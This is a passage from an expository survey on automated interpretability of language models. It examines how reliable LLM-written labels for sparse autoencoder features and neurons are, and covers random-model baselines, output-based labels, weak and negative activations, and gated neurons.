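They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four other versions of it. In two of these, they replaced trained weights with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. They randomised all the weights in one and kept the trained embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back) in the other. A third version used Pythia's published weights from before training.

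The remaining version, a control, kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so "coffee" had a different vector in every sentence. Heap and colleagues expected labels for this version to score no better than chance.

They trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version, at every layer of the smaller models and every second or fourth layer of the larger ones. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

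In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores followed much the same pattern. Training some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens did not change the overall pattern.

It may seem strange that a random model has features at all. But as long as a token always starts out as the same vector, a random network will turn it into another consistent vector. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of superposition. Let z be a list of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time, let D contain their directions, and let ε be a little noise. The input to the network is then x = Dz + ε. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

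Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result has the same form, with WD as the new set of directions. An autoencoder can recover these directions even though the network has learned nothing. In further toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their main result comes from each effect.

Token entropy showed a difference that the scores had not shown. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so deeper features were less tied to a single token. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. The control's features had high entropy in every layer but no describable pattern, so high entropy alone does not indicate meaning.

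Given these results, a high average score doesn't show that a model's features capture anything the model has learned. A random model has plenty of features that respond to a single token, and it is easy to predict where a single token will appear. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar when they randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. With either the directions of the features or their activation patterns fixed at random values, the autoencoders still had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

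Scores do detect some kinds of randomness. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for a randomly initialised autoencoder scored 0.55 on fuzzing, compared with 0.76 for a trained one. An autoencoder needs some way to pick out the consistent directions in its input, even if that input comes from a random model.

We learn much less about explainers from Heap and colleagues' experiment. Entropy is a property of the feature, not of its label, and the researchers did not check whether the labels named tokens where they should have named concepts. The label "the word 'papers'" deserves a high score for a feature that fires only on "papers", whether the model is random or trained.

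The scores of individual features are more informative. In the random versions of Pythia 6.9B, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have lower-scoring labels. These features may have had no shared meaning to find, since the random models had learned nothing, so the low scores don't necessarily show a weakness in the explainer. In the trained model the relationship was weaker, and some features that fired on a wide variety of tokens had high-scoring labels. For those features at least, the explainer found a description that fitted many different tokens.

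Scores also don't fall consistently with depth, as they would if explainers were generally blind to abstraction. They fell in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, but apparently also in randomized versions of those models, where deeper features are no more abstract than shallow ones. Heap and colleagues saw no overall decline in the billion-parameter Pythia model. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found the lowest scores in the earliest layers.

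### Labels from verbalised activations

A more direct test is to label the same features from evidence other than tokens. In 2026 one researcher tried this on 40 features from layer 41 of Google's Gemma 3 27B, chosen at random from those with at least 15 activating snippets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two labels for each feature. It based one on the feature's five strongest snippets. For the other, a natural language autoencoder translated Gemma's activation at the strongest token of each snippet into plain English, and Claude worked from these translations without seeing the snippets.

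When Claude wrote labels from snippets, it tended to name concrete things, such as particular suffixes, currency symbols or Cyrillic verb endings. It more often described syntax when it worked from verbalised activations, such as incomplete structures, opening delimiters or points of transition.

One of the features whose labels differed most concerned Redbubble, a website that sells print-on-demand products. The label from snippets described parts of the word "Redbubble" and common function words in instructions about the site. The label from verbalised activations described guides to listing and selling products online. The three strongest snippets mentioned Redbubble, but the fourth looked like a list of questions and answers from an online honey shop, which only the broader label could cover.

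Neither label fits the seventh snippet, a note about a software bug fix, or the eighth, an encyclopaedia-style article about an Indian forest bandit. The first six snippets look like a clear case of an explainer naming the token and missing the concept, but the feature may have several meanings, or none that anyone could put into words.

The scores didn't show which method was better. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for both. A third test measured how similar labels and snippets were in meaning, and about 40% of the labels were closer to the non-activating snippets. The researcher concluded that either the labels or the tests were broken, and criticised the experiment's design. The explainer was given the five strongest snippets for each feature, while the tests used the next ten, which had weaker activations and often had little to do with the label.

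Each verbalised activation describes everything the model represents at that token, and the feature is only one component of that. A language model is always preparing to predict the next token, so a phrase like "incomplete structure" might fit almost any activation. Such labels are more abstract, but not necessarily more accurate.

Meng and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a language model only the feature's direction. They insert it into the activations of a Gemma 3 model and train the model's later layers to write a label. With the same amount of training data, the 27-billion-parameter model's labels agreed with the existing Neuronpedia labels for 48% of features from layer 16 and 25% of features from layer 53.

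As features become more abstract, either Neuronpedia's text-based labels or the new labels could be getting worse. The new labels could get worse because few later layers remain to process a direction inserted at layer 53. Deep layers may also contain more output features, which are hard to label from the text on which they fire. Like Li and colleagues' explainer, the model learned from Neuronpedia's labels and may share their biases.

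### When the feature really is a token

For many features, naming the token is the right explanation. Heap and colleagues report from experience that a significant share of autoencoder features fire on only one token or a few. Explainers get some of these wrong by adding meaning that isn't there.

The clearest example gave Ronge and colleagues the title of their paper. OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B "references to coffee". They ran the model on a short text about coffee shops and coffins, and the feature fired on "coff" in both. They then had the model continue a sentence about a funeral at which "five people lowered the", and it wrote "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. The sentence kept its topic, which is what we would expect if the feature tracks a piece of spelling.

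They found the same pattern in a feature labelled as about Morocco, which also fired on "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". When they amplified it and asked the model to continue "My day starts", the text mentioned "morning" three times and never mentioned Morocco. Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on exposure in photography.

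Ronge and colleagues selected these examples by hand and tested each with one short text and one or two prompts, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. The same model also has a coffee feature in layer 18 that fires on "espresso" and on coffee-related words in German and Japanese. Its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", seems fair. A reader could not tell from the two labels that this feature responds to a subject and the other to four letters.

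Heap and colleagues' paper shows similar errors in the labels for a random sample of features. In an untrained version of Pythia, the snippets that most strongly activated one feature all contained the word "trainers", referring to tennis coaching, medical simulators and sports shoes, but its label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". In a randomised version, another feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

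These models had learned nothing about coaching or authority, so those concepts must have come from the explainer. The published examples include only the three strongest snippets for each feature, and the explanation may also have been based on weaker ones. Even so, "the word 'trainers'" would have been a better start to the explanation.

Ordinary English makes this mistake easier. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, describe a feature that fires on the number 54. The explainer labeled it "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference" and also associated it with events. Boggust and colleagues instead have the explainer write in a small formal language, where it must choose between an exact string, the forms of one word, and a category of meaning. For this feature, it chose the exact string "54". Across 100 features per layer of GPT-2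 and Gemma 2 2B, the formal labels scored about as well as ordinary ones.

The choice of snippets can also make a string of letters look like a concept. When Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer only the strongest examples for one feature, its label described a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they included weaker examples, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy", and its fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider range of snippets showed that this feature responds to a token, whereas for the feature about leftovers a wider range hid the meaning.

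Something similar may have happened to the coffee feature in layer 29. People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so its strongest snippets may have contained nothing but coffee. The published labels for the same model include "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins" for a feature in layer 1, so the explainer can recognise the pattern when it has the evidence.

Researchers could edit the text to find such errors, rather than wait for a snippet that happens to reveal them. In 2024 EleutherAI suggested replacing the active tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, or keeping the tokens and changing the words around them. A feature that tracks coffee as a subject should activate on "coffee" and "espresso" but not "coffin", while a feature that tracks "coff" should activate on "coffee" and "coffin" but not "espresso".

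## Describing inputs when the feature matters for its output

With enough well-chosen text, an explainer could work out whether a feature tracks coffee or only the string "coff". Some features, however, are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

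Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes some property of the model's output that is easy to explain in plain language. The reputation feature fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next. For instance, to use two made-up examples, it might fire on "its" in "The bank was anxious to protect its" and on "a" in "Over the years she had earned a". An explainer that looks for what the marked tokens have in common could easily write "determiners before a noun". To do better, it would have to work out what the model predicts will come next at each point, which means redoing much of the model's computation. Paulo and colleagues expect this to be especially hard when a highly capable model is doing a difficult task, though the feature's effect on the output may still be easy to describe.

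The next word often appears in the snippet, so the explainer might detect the pattern. But nothing marks that word as important, and the text may continue with a word to which the model assigned low probability. Lin's prompt, which produced the label "say 8", at least lists the following tokens separately.

Many other features respond to a clear kind of text but promote something else. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai. The label "tourism" correctly describes the text that activates the feature, and misleads only a reader who takes it to describe what the feature does.

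### Reading the effect from the weights

The cheapest output evidence requires no text at all, only the feature's direction in the decoder, v. At the end of the model, a matrix W_U with one row per token turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Vocabulary projection applies this last step directly to the feature:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales the vector just before the model applies W_U. Apart from some learned constants, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The tokens with the largest entries in w are those the feature should promote, and the tokens with the smallest are those it should suppress.

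Suppose v = (3, 1). Its entries have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so LayerNorm(v) = (1, −1). If the row of W_U for "reputation" is (2, −1), its score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. A row of (1, −1) for "image" gives 2, a row of (1, 1) for "banana" gives 0, and a row of (−1, 1) for "river" gives −2. An explainer given the top tokens, "reputation" and "image", would have little trouble labeling the feature.

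The formula skips every layer between the feature and the output, which matters little for a feature near the end of the model but a lot for an early one. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 whose top projected tokens were all forms of "primary", the word it fires on. When they amplified the feature strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary", so the projection had recovered the feature's input rather than its effect. According to Liu and colleagues, projections often recover the input in shallow layers and become more reliable closer to the output.

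A more direct method is to change the feature's value while the model runs and see which tokens become more likely. This captures whatever the later layers do with the feature. Researchers have to choose how much to change the value, since too much amplification produces gibberish. They also have to choose which prompts to use, since a feature may behave differently in text where it wouldn't normally fire.

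### Comparing text-based and output-based labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that an explainer model, GPT-4o mini, wrote from three kinds of evidence. In MaxAct, the usual method, the explainer reads top-activating examples. In VocabProj, it reads the top and bottom 50 tokens of the feature's vocabulary projection. In TokenChange, it reads the tokens whose scores change most, averaged over 32 random prompts, when the researchers fix the feature at a high value.

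They tested each label twice. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This standard is lenient because one activating sentence can be enough, but a label fails if none of its sentences activates the feature.

For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers held the feature at four values. They did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

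For features from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer), VocabProj labels passed the output test 56.5% of the time and TokenChange labels 54.9%, compared with 49.2% for MaxAct. MaxAct did better on the input test, though a label based on both kinds of output evidence came within 3.5 points of it. The pattern was less clear elsewhere. These are the pass rates, in percent, for features from GPT-2's residual stream and from the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B:

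| Evidence | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test | Llama, input test | Llama, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 44.4 | 44.1 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| VocabProj | 23.7 | 42.8 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| All three, in one prompt | 60.4 | 47.2 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| All three labels, joined | 42.4 | 46.9 | 39.1 | 55.5 |

Output-based labels are not consistently better than input-based ones, even at describing outputs. Given margins of error between 2 and 3 points, the three single methods did equally well on the output test for GPT-2, and only TokenChange had a slight edge for Llama. On the input test, both output-based methods did much worse than the input-based method.

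Combining the evidence helped much more consistently. Giving the explainer all the evidence at once raised the pass rate on GPT-2's input test from 44.4% to 60.4%, which is surprising because output evidence alone did so poorly on that test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative label gives Gemini a better chance of writing at least one sentence that activates the feature. If they are right, some of the gain comes from the test being lenient. But six graduate students who rated labels for 100 Gemma features also preferred the combined labels, for both inputs and outputs.

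Text-based labels did well above chance on the output test because what a feature responds to and what it promotes are often related. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma features, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features, and the VocabProj label was a more general version of the MaxAct label for 23%. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The labels had no clear relation for the remaining 13%.

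Liu and colleagues found a larger gap between inputs and outputs. Of 215 Gemma features with good descriptions of both, only 29.3% had the same meaning in both. For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related, such as tourism and Malibu, and for 7% there was no apparent connection. One feature fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact shares depend on where one draws the line between the same concept and a related one. Two researchers who sorted 40 features into these categories agreed on only 70% of them.

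### Features that seemed dead

Text-based labelling needs at least one text that activates the feature. Features that never fire on the corpus count as dead and get no label. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, they made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 autoencoders. But even a dead feature has a decoder direction, so output evidence is still available.

The team tried to activate 1,850 supposedly dead features of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output labels, and the team built another 1,450 prompts from random combinations of the feature's top and bottom output tokens. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt consisting of a start-of-text marker and a single token was enough.

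One of the revived features, in layer 23, had a VocabProj label about gaming, players and game mechanics. It fired on a sentence about player agency and branching narratives, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about games. Features like this had seemed dead because the corpus lacked text that activated them.

The overall figures are harder to interpret. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some features might have fired by accident, and the paper has no comparison with prompts made of unrelated tokens. One activation after a start-of-text marker also doesn't show that a feature does anything in ordinary text.

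### Scoring a label by its effect

Detection and fuzzing would give a low score to a perfect label for the reputation feature, because "words about reputation" poorly predicts where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues therefore developed intervention scoring, which tests a label against the text the model writes.

They start with passages on which the feature fires and cut each one off at the first token where it does. The model continues each passage twice, by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads each continuation and estimates how probable the label z is as a description of what the passage contains an unusual amount of. The score is

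S = average of [log p(z | amplified text) − log p(z | normal text)]

taken over 30 passages. If the label "reputation" has a probability of 2% after an amplified continuation and 0.5% after the normal one, that passage contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A label that fits both continuations equally well contributes nothing.

Any feature becomes easy to describe if the steering is strong enough, because the model then writes the same few tokens whatever the prompt. To keep the comparison fair, Paulo and colleagues adjust the steering strength for each feature until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured as a KL divergence.

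The labels in this test also drew on output evidence, since the explainer saw ten other passages and the tokens that amplifying the feature made more likely. In layer 32, these labels scored higher for trained features than for features of a random autoencoder, and higher than labels shuffled between features, so the score does reflect something real.

Paulo and colleagues then compared each feature's intervention score with the fuzzing score of its ordinary, text-based label. The correlation was slightly negative, so on average, features with harder-to-describe inputs had outputs that were a little easier to describe. Some features that seem incoherent when explained from text may just need a different kind of label.

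But a slight correlation is of little use for picking out which ones, because a feature with a low fuzzing score could be either an output feature or noise. The correlation also nearly disappeared in other layers. In early layers, intervention scores were low for almost every feature. Layer 41, the last layer, also showed little correlation, even though output features should be easiest to find there. Paulo and colleagues are unsure why.

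### The middle of the model

Output evidence is weakest for features that affect the output through other features. Arad and colleagues looked for such features by computing two scores for 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both based on the feature's top 20 projected tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how far amplifying the feature raises a listed token among the model's predictions after the words "In my experience,".

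In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between typically scored low on both. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles, neither tied to particular input tokens nor strongly promoting particular output tokens.

A low output score doesn't prove that a feature has no describable effect, because effects that differ from the projected list don't add to the score. For example, the "primary" feature had an output score of almost zero, even though strong amplification reliably produced "school".

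Liu and colleagues' results suggest that many of these effects can be put into words. They built an agent that describes a feature's effect, checks the description against the tokens that rise and fall when it amplifies the feature, and revises the description over up to ten rounds. A description's score is the share of the total rise it covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that fell. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, the agent averaged 0.637, compared with 0.108 for TokenChange labels. The averages were 0.617 and 0.194 in layer 12, near the middle of the model, and 0.733 and 0.461 in layer 24.

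So at least part of the weakness in early and middle layers comes from the simpler method, which amplifies features in random prompts instead of in text where they already fire. These numbers probably overstate the agent's advantage, because the agent revises its descriptions using the same score. It can also change the prompt and the strength of the intervention, so it may settle on conditions where the effect looks unusually clear.

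Methods that rely on lists of tokens can't describe some features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention features that track a token's position in the text, which no word in the vocabulary expresses. Their methods also don't separate what a feature promotes from what it suppresses, so a label may name the right concept but get the direction of the effect wrong.

### When a label needs both kinds of evidence

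Output evidence is usually unnecessary for finding the texts on which a feature fires. Activating text is not a reliable guide for steering the model, but it is less clear how much the available output measures help. On a steering benchmark with Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues discarded features with output scores below 0.1, which raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Liu and colleagues tried the same kind of filter on the 2B model and saw no such gain, though selecting features by their agent's descriptions of both inputs and outputs scored 23% higher than using no filter. The reason for the disagreement is unknown because the studies used different models, judges, instructions and steering strengths.

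Explaining what a feature contributes to a particular answer requires knowing both what activates it and which words it promotes. Liu and colleagues found that one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Its Neuronpedia label is "Isolation and individualism", so someone auditing the model for hostile language would probably skip it if they saw only the label. An auditor who saw only the promoted words would know that the feature makes the model's language harsher, but not that "alone" activates it.

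## Weak and negative activations

An explainer that reads text usually receives little beyond a unit's strongest positive activations. These examples are the easiest to interpret, but even the next few can look quite different. For example, neither label for the Redbubble feature fitted its seventh or eighth snippet.

Researchers leave out weak activations because they are numerous and hard to interpret, and may be mostly noise. They leave out negative activations largely from habit. In older networks with the ReLU function, a neuron with a negative input produced zero, so there was nothing to label. Most current language models use functions that let some negative values through, and their neurons can have large negative activations.

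### Recall by decile

A label's recall is the share of a unit's activations that it covers. To find out whether recall depends on strength, we can sort the snippets on which a unit fires by their strongest activation and divide them into ten groups of equal size, called deciles. For each decile d,

recall(d) = activating snippets in d that the scorer accepts / all activating snippets in d

Because the groups are the same size, overall recall is the average of the ten values. Suppose a label has a recall of 0.95 in the top decile, 0.80 in each of the next four and 0.40 in each of the bottom five. Its overall recall is

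0.1 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.615

A test that took its activating snippets only from the top decile would give a score of 0.95. The label would look nearly complete, although it misses more than a third of the snippets on which the unit fires.

Recall has to be read together with specificity, the share of non-activating snippets that the scorer rejects. For example, the label "any English text" would have a recall close to 1 in every decile but a specificity close to 0.

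*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) noted that testing labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts might make activations easy to predict. It therefore also reported scores on random texts alone, to check how well labels written from top examples explained the full range of activations. Later studies measured detection separately for each activation decile. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, did this for 1,000 random features.

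### Top, random and stratified examples

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels. They had Llama 3.1 70B label more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B from three kinds of selection: only the top-activating examples, a random sample of all activating examples, or a stratified sample with a fixed number from each part of the activation range. They then scored every label with their usual test, which uses ten activating snippets from each decile.

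Labels written from top examples were the best at rejecting non-activating snippets. On activating snippets outside the top of the range, they were less accurate than labels written from random or stratified samples, and the gap was widest in the lowest deciles. All three kinds of label did worse on weak activations than on strong ones, but the drop was largest for labels written from top examples.

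The median scores hardly reflect this. The embedding score in the last column measures whether a label is closer in meaning to activating snippets than to non-activating ones.

| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on all three. The choice of examples changed the median detection score by only 0.02, and the embedding score was actually higher with the top examples.

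The differences are small partly because detection averages recall and specificity. In an invented example, a narrow label has a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.94, for a detection score of 0.72, while a broader label has 0.60 and 0.88, for a score of 0.74. The broader label matches a fifth more of the snippets that activate the unit, but it also wrongly matches twice as many of the others. The score rises by only 0.02 because these changes largely offset each other in the average.

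So stratified sampling can replace one error with another by making labels too broad, as it did for the leftovers feature. Showing the explainer more examples might help it find what strong and weak activations have in common, but the gains soon level off. The median detection score rose from 0.71 with ten examples to 0.74 with forty, but was 0.73 with sixty.

Sampling across the activation range has nonetheless become a standard option. Kim and colleagues, for instance, collected 20 activating examples per feature this way. But the Neuronpedia labels they used were written from other inputs, so a reader who looks up a label can't assume it describes the whole range.

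*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) provides similar evidence for neurons. It compares two kinds of label for 150 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The first kind came from a pipeline that generates candidate labels from top-activating texts and keeps the ones that best predict activations. The second kind came from splitting each neuron's weights into simpler directions, describing each direction and combining the descriptions. A language model then read a text on which the neuron fired and chose the label that better explained the activation.

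The weight-based labels had their largest lead on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of comparisons. They nearly tied with a simpler baseline, which used top-activating texts and vocabulary projections, on the top 100 texts and beat it on lower-ranked ones. Labels made from top examples therefore do relatively worse even on activations that are still fairly strong. The comparison didn't include the weakest activations, so it provides little evidence about them.

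### An early warning from BERT

Researchers knew the danger of relying on top examples before anyone used language models as explainers. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, examined neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Judging by its top-activating sentences in one dataset, a neuron often seemed to encode a single, simple concept, but its top sentences in another dataset suggested a different one.

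Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vector space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder's features are also linear combinations of neurons, so their labels could in principle be subject to the same illusion.

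They varied the dataset and not the strength of the activations, but the two are related, because whether an activation counts as weak depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on song titles in one dataset and only 6 on historical dates in another. Someone who sees only the second dataset will label the neuron "historical dates". If we combine the datasets, the dates fall to the middle of the range, and someone who reads only the top examples will label it "song titles".

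### Are weak activations noise?

If weak activations are mostly noise, it is reasonable to ignore them when labeling a neuron or feature. A label that covered them all would be worse, because it would have to describe inputs that caused activation only by chance.

Some weak activations are probably noise caused by superposition. The directions a model uses for different concepts overlap, so a token can slightly activate a unit whose concept is unrelated to it. Suppose the directions for a "coffee" feature and for "courtroom" have a dot product of 0.1. A token that represents "courtroom" with a strength of 10 then contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the coffee feature. If the feature's offset is −0.5, it fires with a strength of 0.5. The label "coffee" correctly excludes this activation.

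Even a perfect label may therefore be limited to a recall well below 1 in the bottom deciles. But noise should look random, so if people can still recognise a common pattern in weakly activating snippets, at least some of those activations carry information.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested this with an intruder task that doesn't use labels. Participants see five snippets and have to find the intruder, the only one on which a feature doesn't fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the snippets came from the highest activation deciles.

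Accuracy was lower in the lower deciles but still significantly better than guessing, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features. At least for those features, weak activations are usually about something a reader can recognise. The lower accuracy for other features could come from more noise or from real but subtle patterns.

An activation can also follow a pattern without affecting what the model does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effects directly, though in an image classifier, ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero (strictly, one channel, which detects the same pattern all over an image) and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then sorted the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the strongest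 activation.

| Share of images, from the strongest down | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

Each of the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly mattered more than seven times as much as the average image, but together they accounted for only about 1.5% of the neuron's impact. Some labelling methods for image models use only 15 images per neuron. Strong activations mattered more in later layers, but even in the last group of layers the top 10% of images accounted for only 39% of the impact.

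These figures may overstate how much weak activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng added up the absolute size of each change, so an accidental effect counts as much as a useful one. The neurons also differ from sparse features, which are zero on nearly all inputs. Still, noise is unlikely to explain one of the examples, a neuron in the last group of layers that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on the images that activate it most strongly would leave out the animals.

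One remedy is to describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts. For a snow neuron, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The weights predict how strongly the neuron will respond to an image. A concept that activates the neuron only weakly can be included with a small weight, which an ordinary label can't express.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides some evidence that different activation strengths of a neuron carry different information in language models. To remove a concept from a model, the researchers suppressed neurons only when their activations were in the range associated with that concept. This harmed performance on the concept about as much as suppressing the neurons entirely, but did less damage to other concepts and increased perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) much less. If activations outside the range were only noise,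 suppressing them as well should have made little difference.

Weak activations are noisier than strong ones, but not noisy enough to ignore. How much of the activation range a label should cover depends on the unit, and recall by decile helps decide. If recall falls gradually and intruder tests still work in the lower deciles, the label is probably too narrow. If even people can't find a pattern in those deciles, a label that describes only the stronger activations may be the best available, provided that this limit is stated in the label.

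### How a gated neuron gets its sign

Negative activations raise a different issue, because they can be as strong as positive ones. They occur in the gated neurons of many recent models, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain how these neurons work. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_in. Its activation on a vector x is

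a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The neuron then multiplies its output vector, w_out, by its activation, a, and adds the result to the residual stream. Gemma uses GELU, a similar function, instead of Swish.

For large positive z, Swish(z) is close to z. For large negative z it is close to zero, as ReLU would be, but in between it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The product can therefore be positive or negative in two ways each:

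| Gate input (w_gate · x) | Linear input (w_in · x) | Swish of the gate input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | +2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |

In the second row, the neuron subtracts 2.64 times its output vector from the residual stream. The effect is as large as in the first row but in the opposite direction. If the output vector promotes "hot" and suppresses "cold", the neuron now promotes "cold" and suppresses "hot". An explainer given only the most positive examples is never shown the texts where this happens.

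The first and third rows show that a neuron can also fire positively for two different reasons. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate input would need a linear input of about −9.5 to reach an activation of 2.64. Positive activations from a negative gate input will therefore mostly be weak and seldom appear among the top examples, so an explainer could miss them even if it reads only positive examples.

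Which activations count as positive is also arbitrary. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, a neuron behaves exactly the same if we reverse the signs of both w_in and w_out. The first reversal makes every positive activation negative, and the second cancels the effect on the output. But an explainer that used the most positive examples would now read what had been the most negative ones, and might write an entirely different label.

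### Neurons with a meaningful negative side

Avrahamy and colleagues examined neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B in detail. Its strongest positive example, with an activation of +2.76, is a line of C code full of comparisons and minus signs. Another, at +2.74, explains that x − y gives the same result as x + (−y). Based on these examples, the neuron appears to respond to technical text about signs and negation.

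Its strongest negative example, which begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817", has an activation of −4.53, considerably further from zero. Another strong negative example, at −3.49, contains "for many years". On the negative side, the neuron responds to delay and duration. If we reversed the signs of w_in and w_out, these texts would be its top examples, and the obvious label would be about time.

The neuron's output also depends on the sign of its activation. When it fires positively, it promotes "negative", "positive", dashes and the brackets that close a line of code. When it fires negatively, it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". Both sides may relate to negation, but no short label for one would lead a reader to expect the other.

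Gerstner and Schütze describe other such neurons in OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One promotes the word "when" if it fires negatively. Many of its largest negative activations are on "at" in texts where "at once" would make sense. The researchers suspect that OLMo learned the odd continuation "at when" from machine-made paraphrases, in which software had replaced "once" with its supposed synonym "when".

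Another neuron, in the last layer, combines all these complications. Its output vector points away from forms of the word "again", so the neuron promotes "again" when it fires negatively. Strong positive activations often fall on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where the neuron may be suppressing "again". The strong negative activations have no obvious connection with the word, but some weaker ones fall on tokens that "again" could plausibly follow, such as "once". In those cases the gate input is slightly negative and the linear input is positive, as in the last row of the table above, so the neuron makes "again" more likely.

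A label based on the top positive examples would, at best, describe the neuron as suppressing "again" and miss the contexts in which it promotes the word. Reading the most negative examples wouldn't correct the label, because the informative negative activations are weak.

These neurons don't show how common the problem is. Gerstner and Schütze chose late-layer neurons because they seemed likely to be interpretable, and they interpret the "again" neuron only tentatively. They also found that many of the neurons had a much larger maximum activation on one side than on the other, and that the larger side was often easier to interpret. If most neurons are lopsided in this way, a label for the side with the larger activations may be enough.

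### Zeroing negative pre-activations

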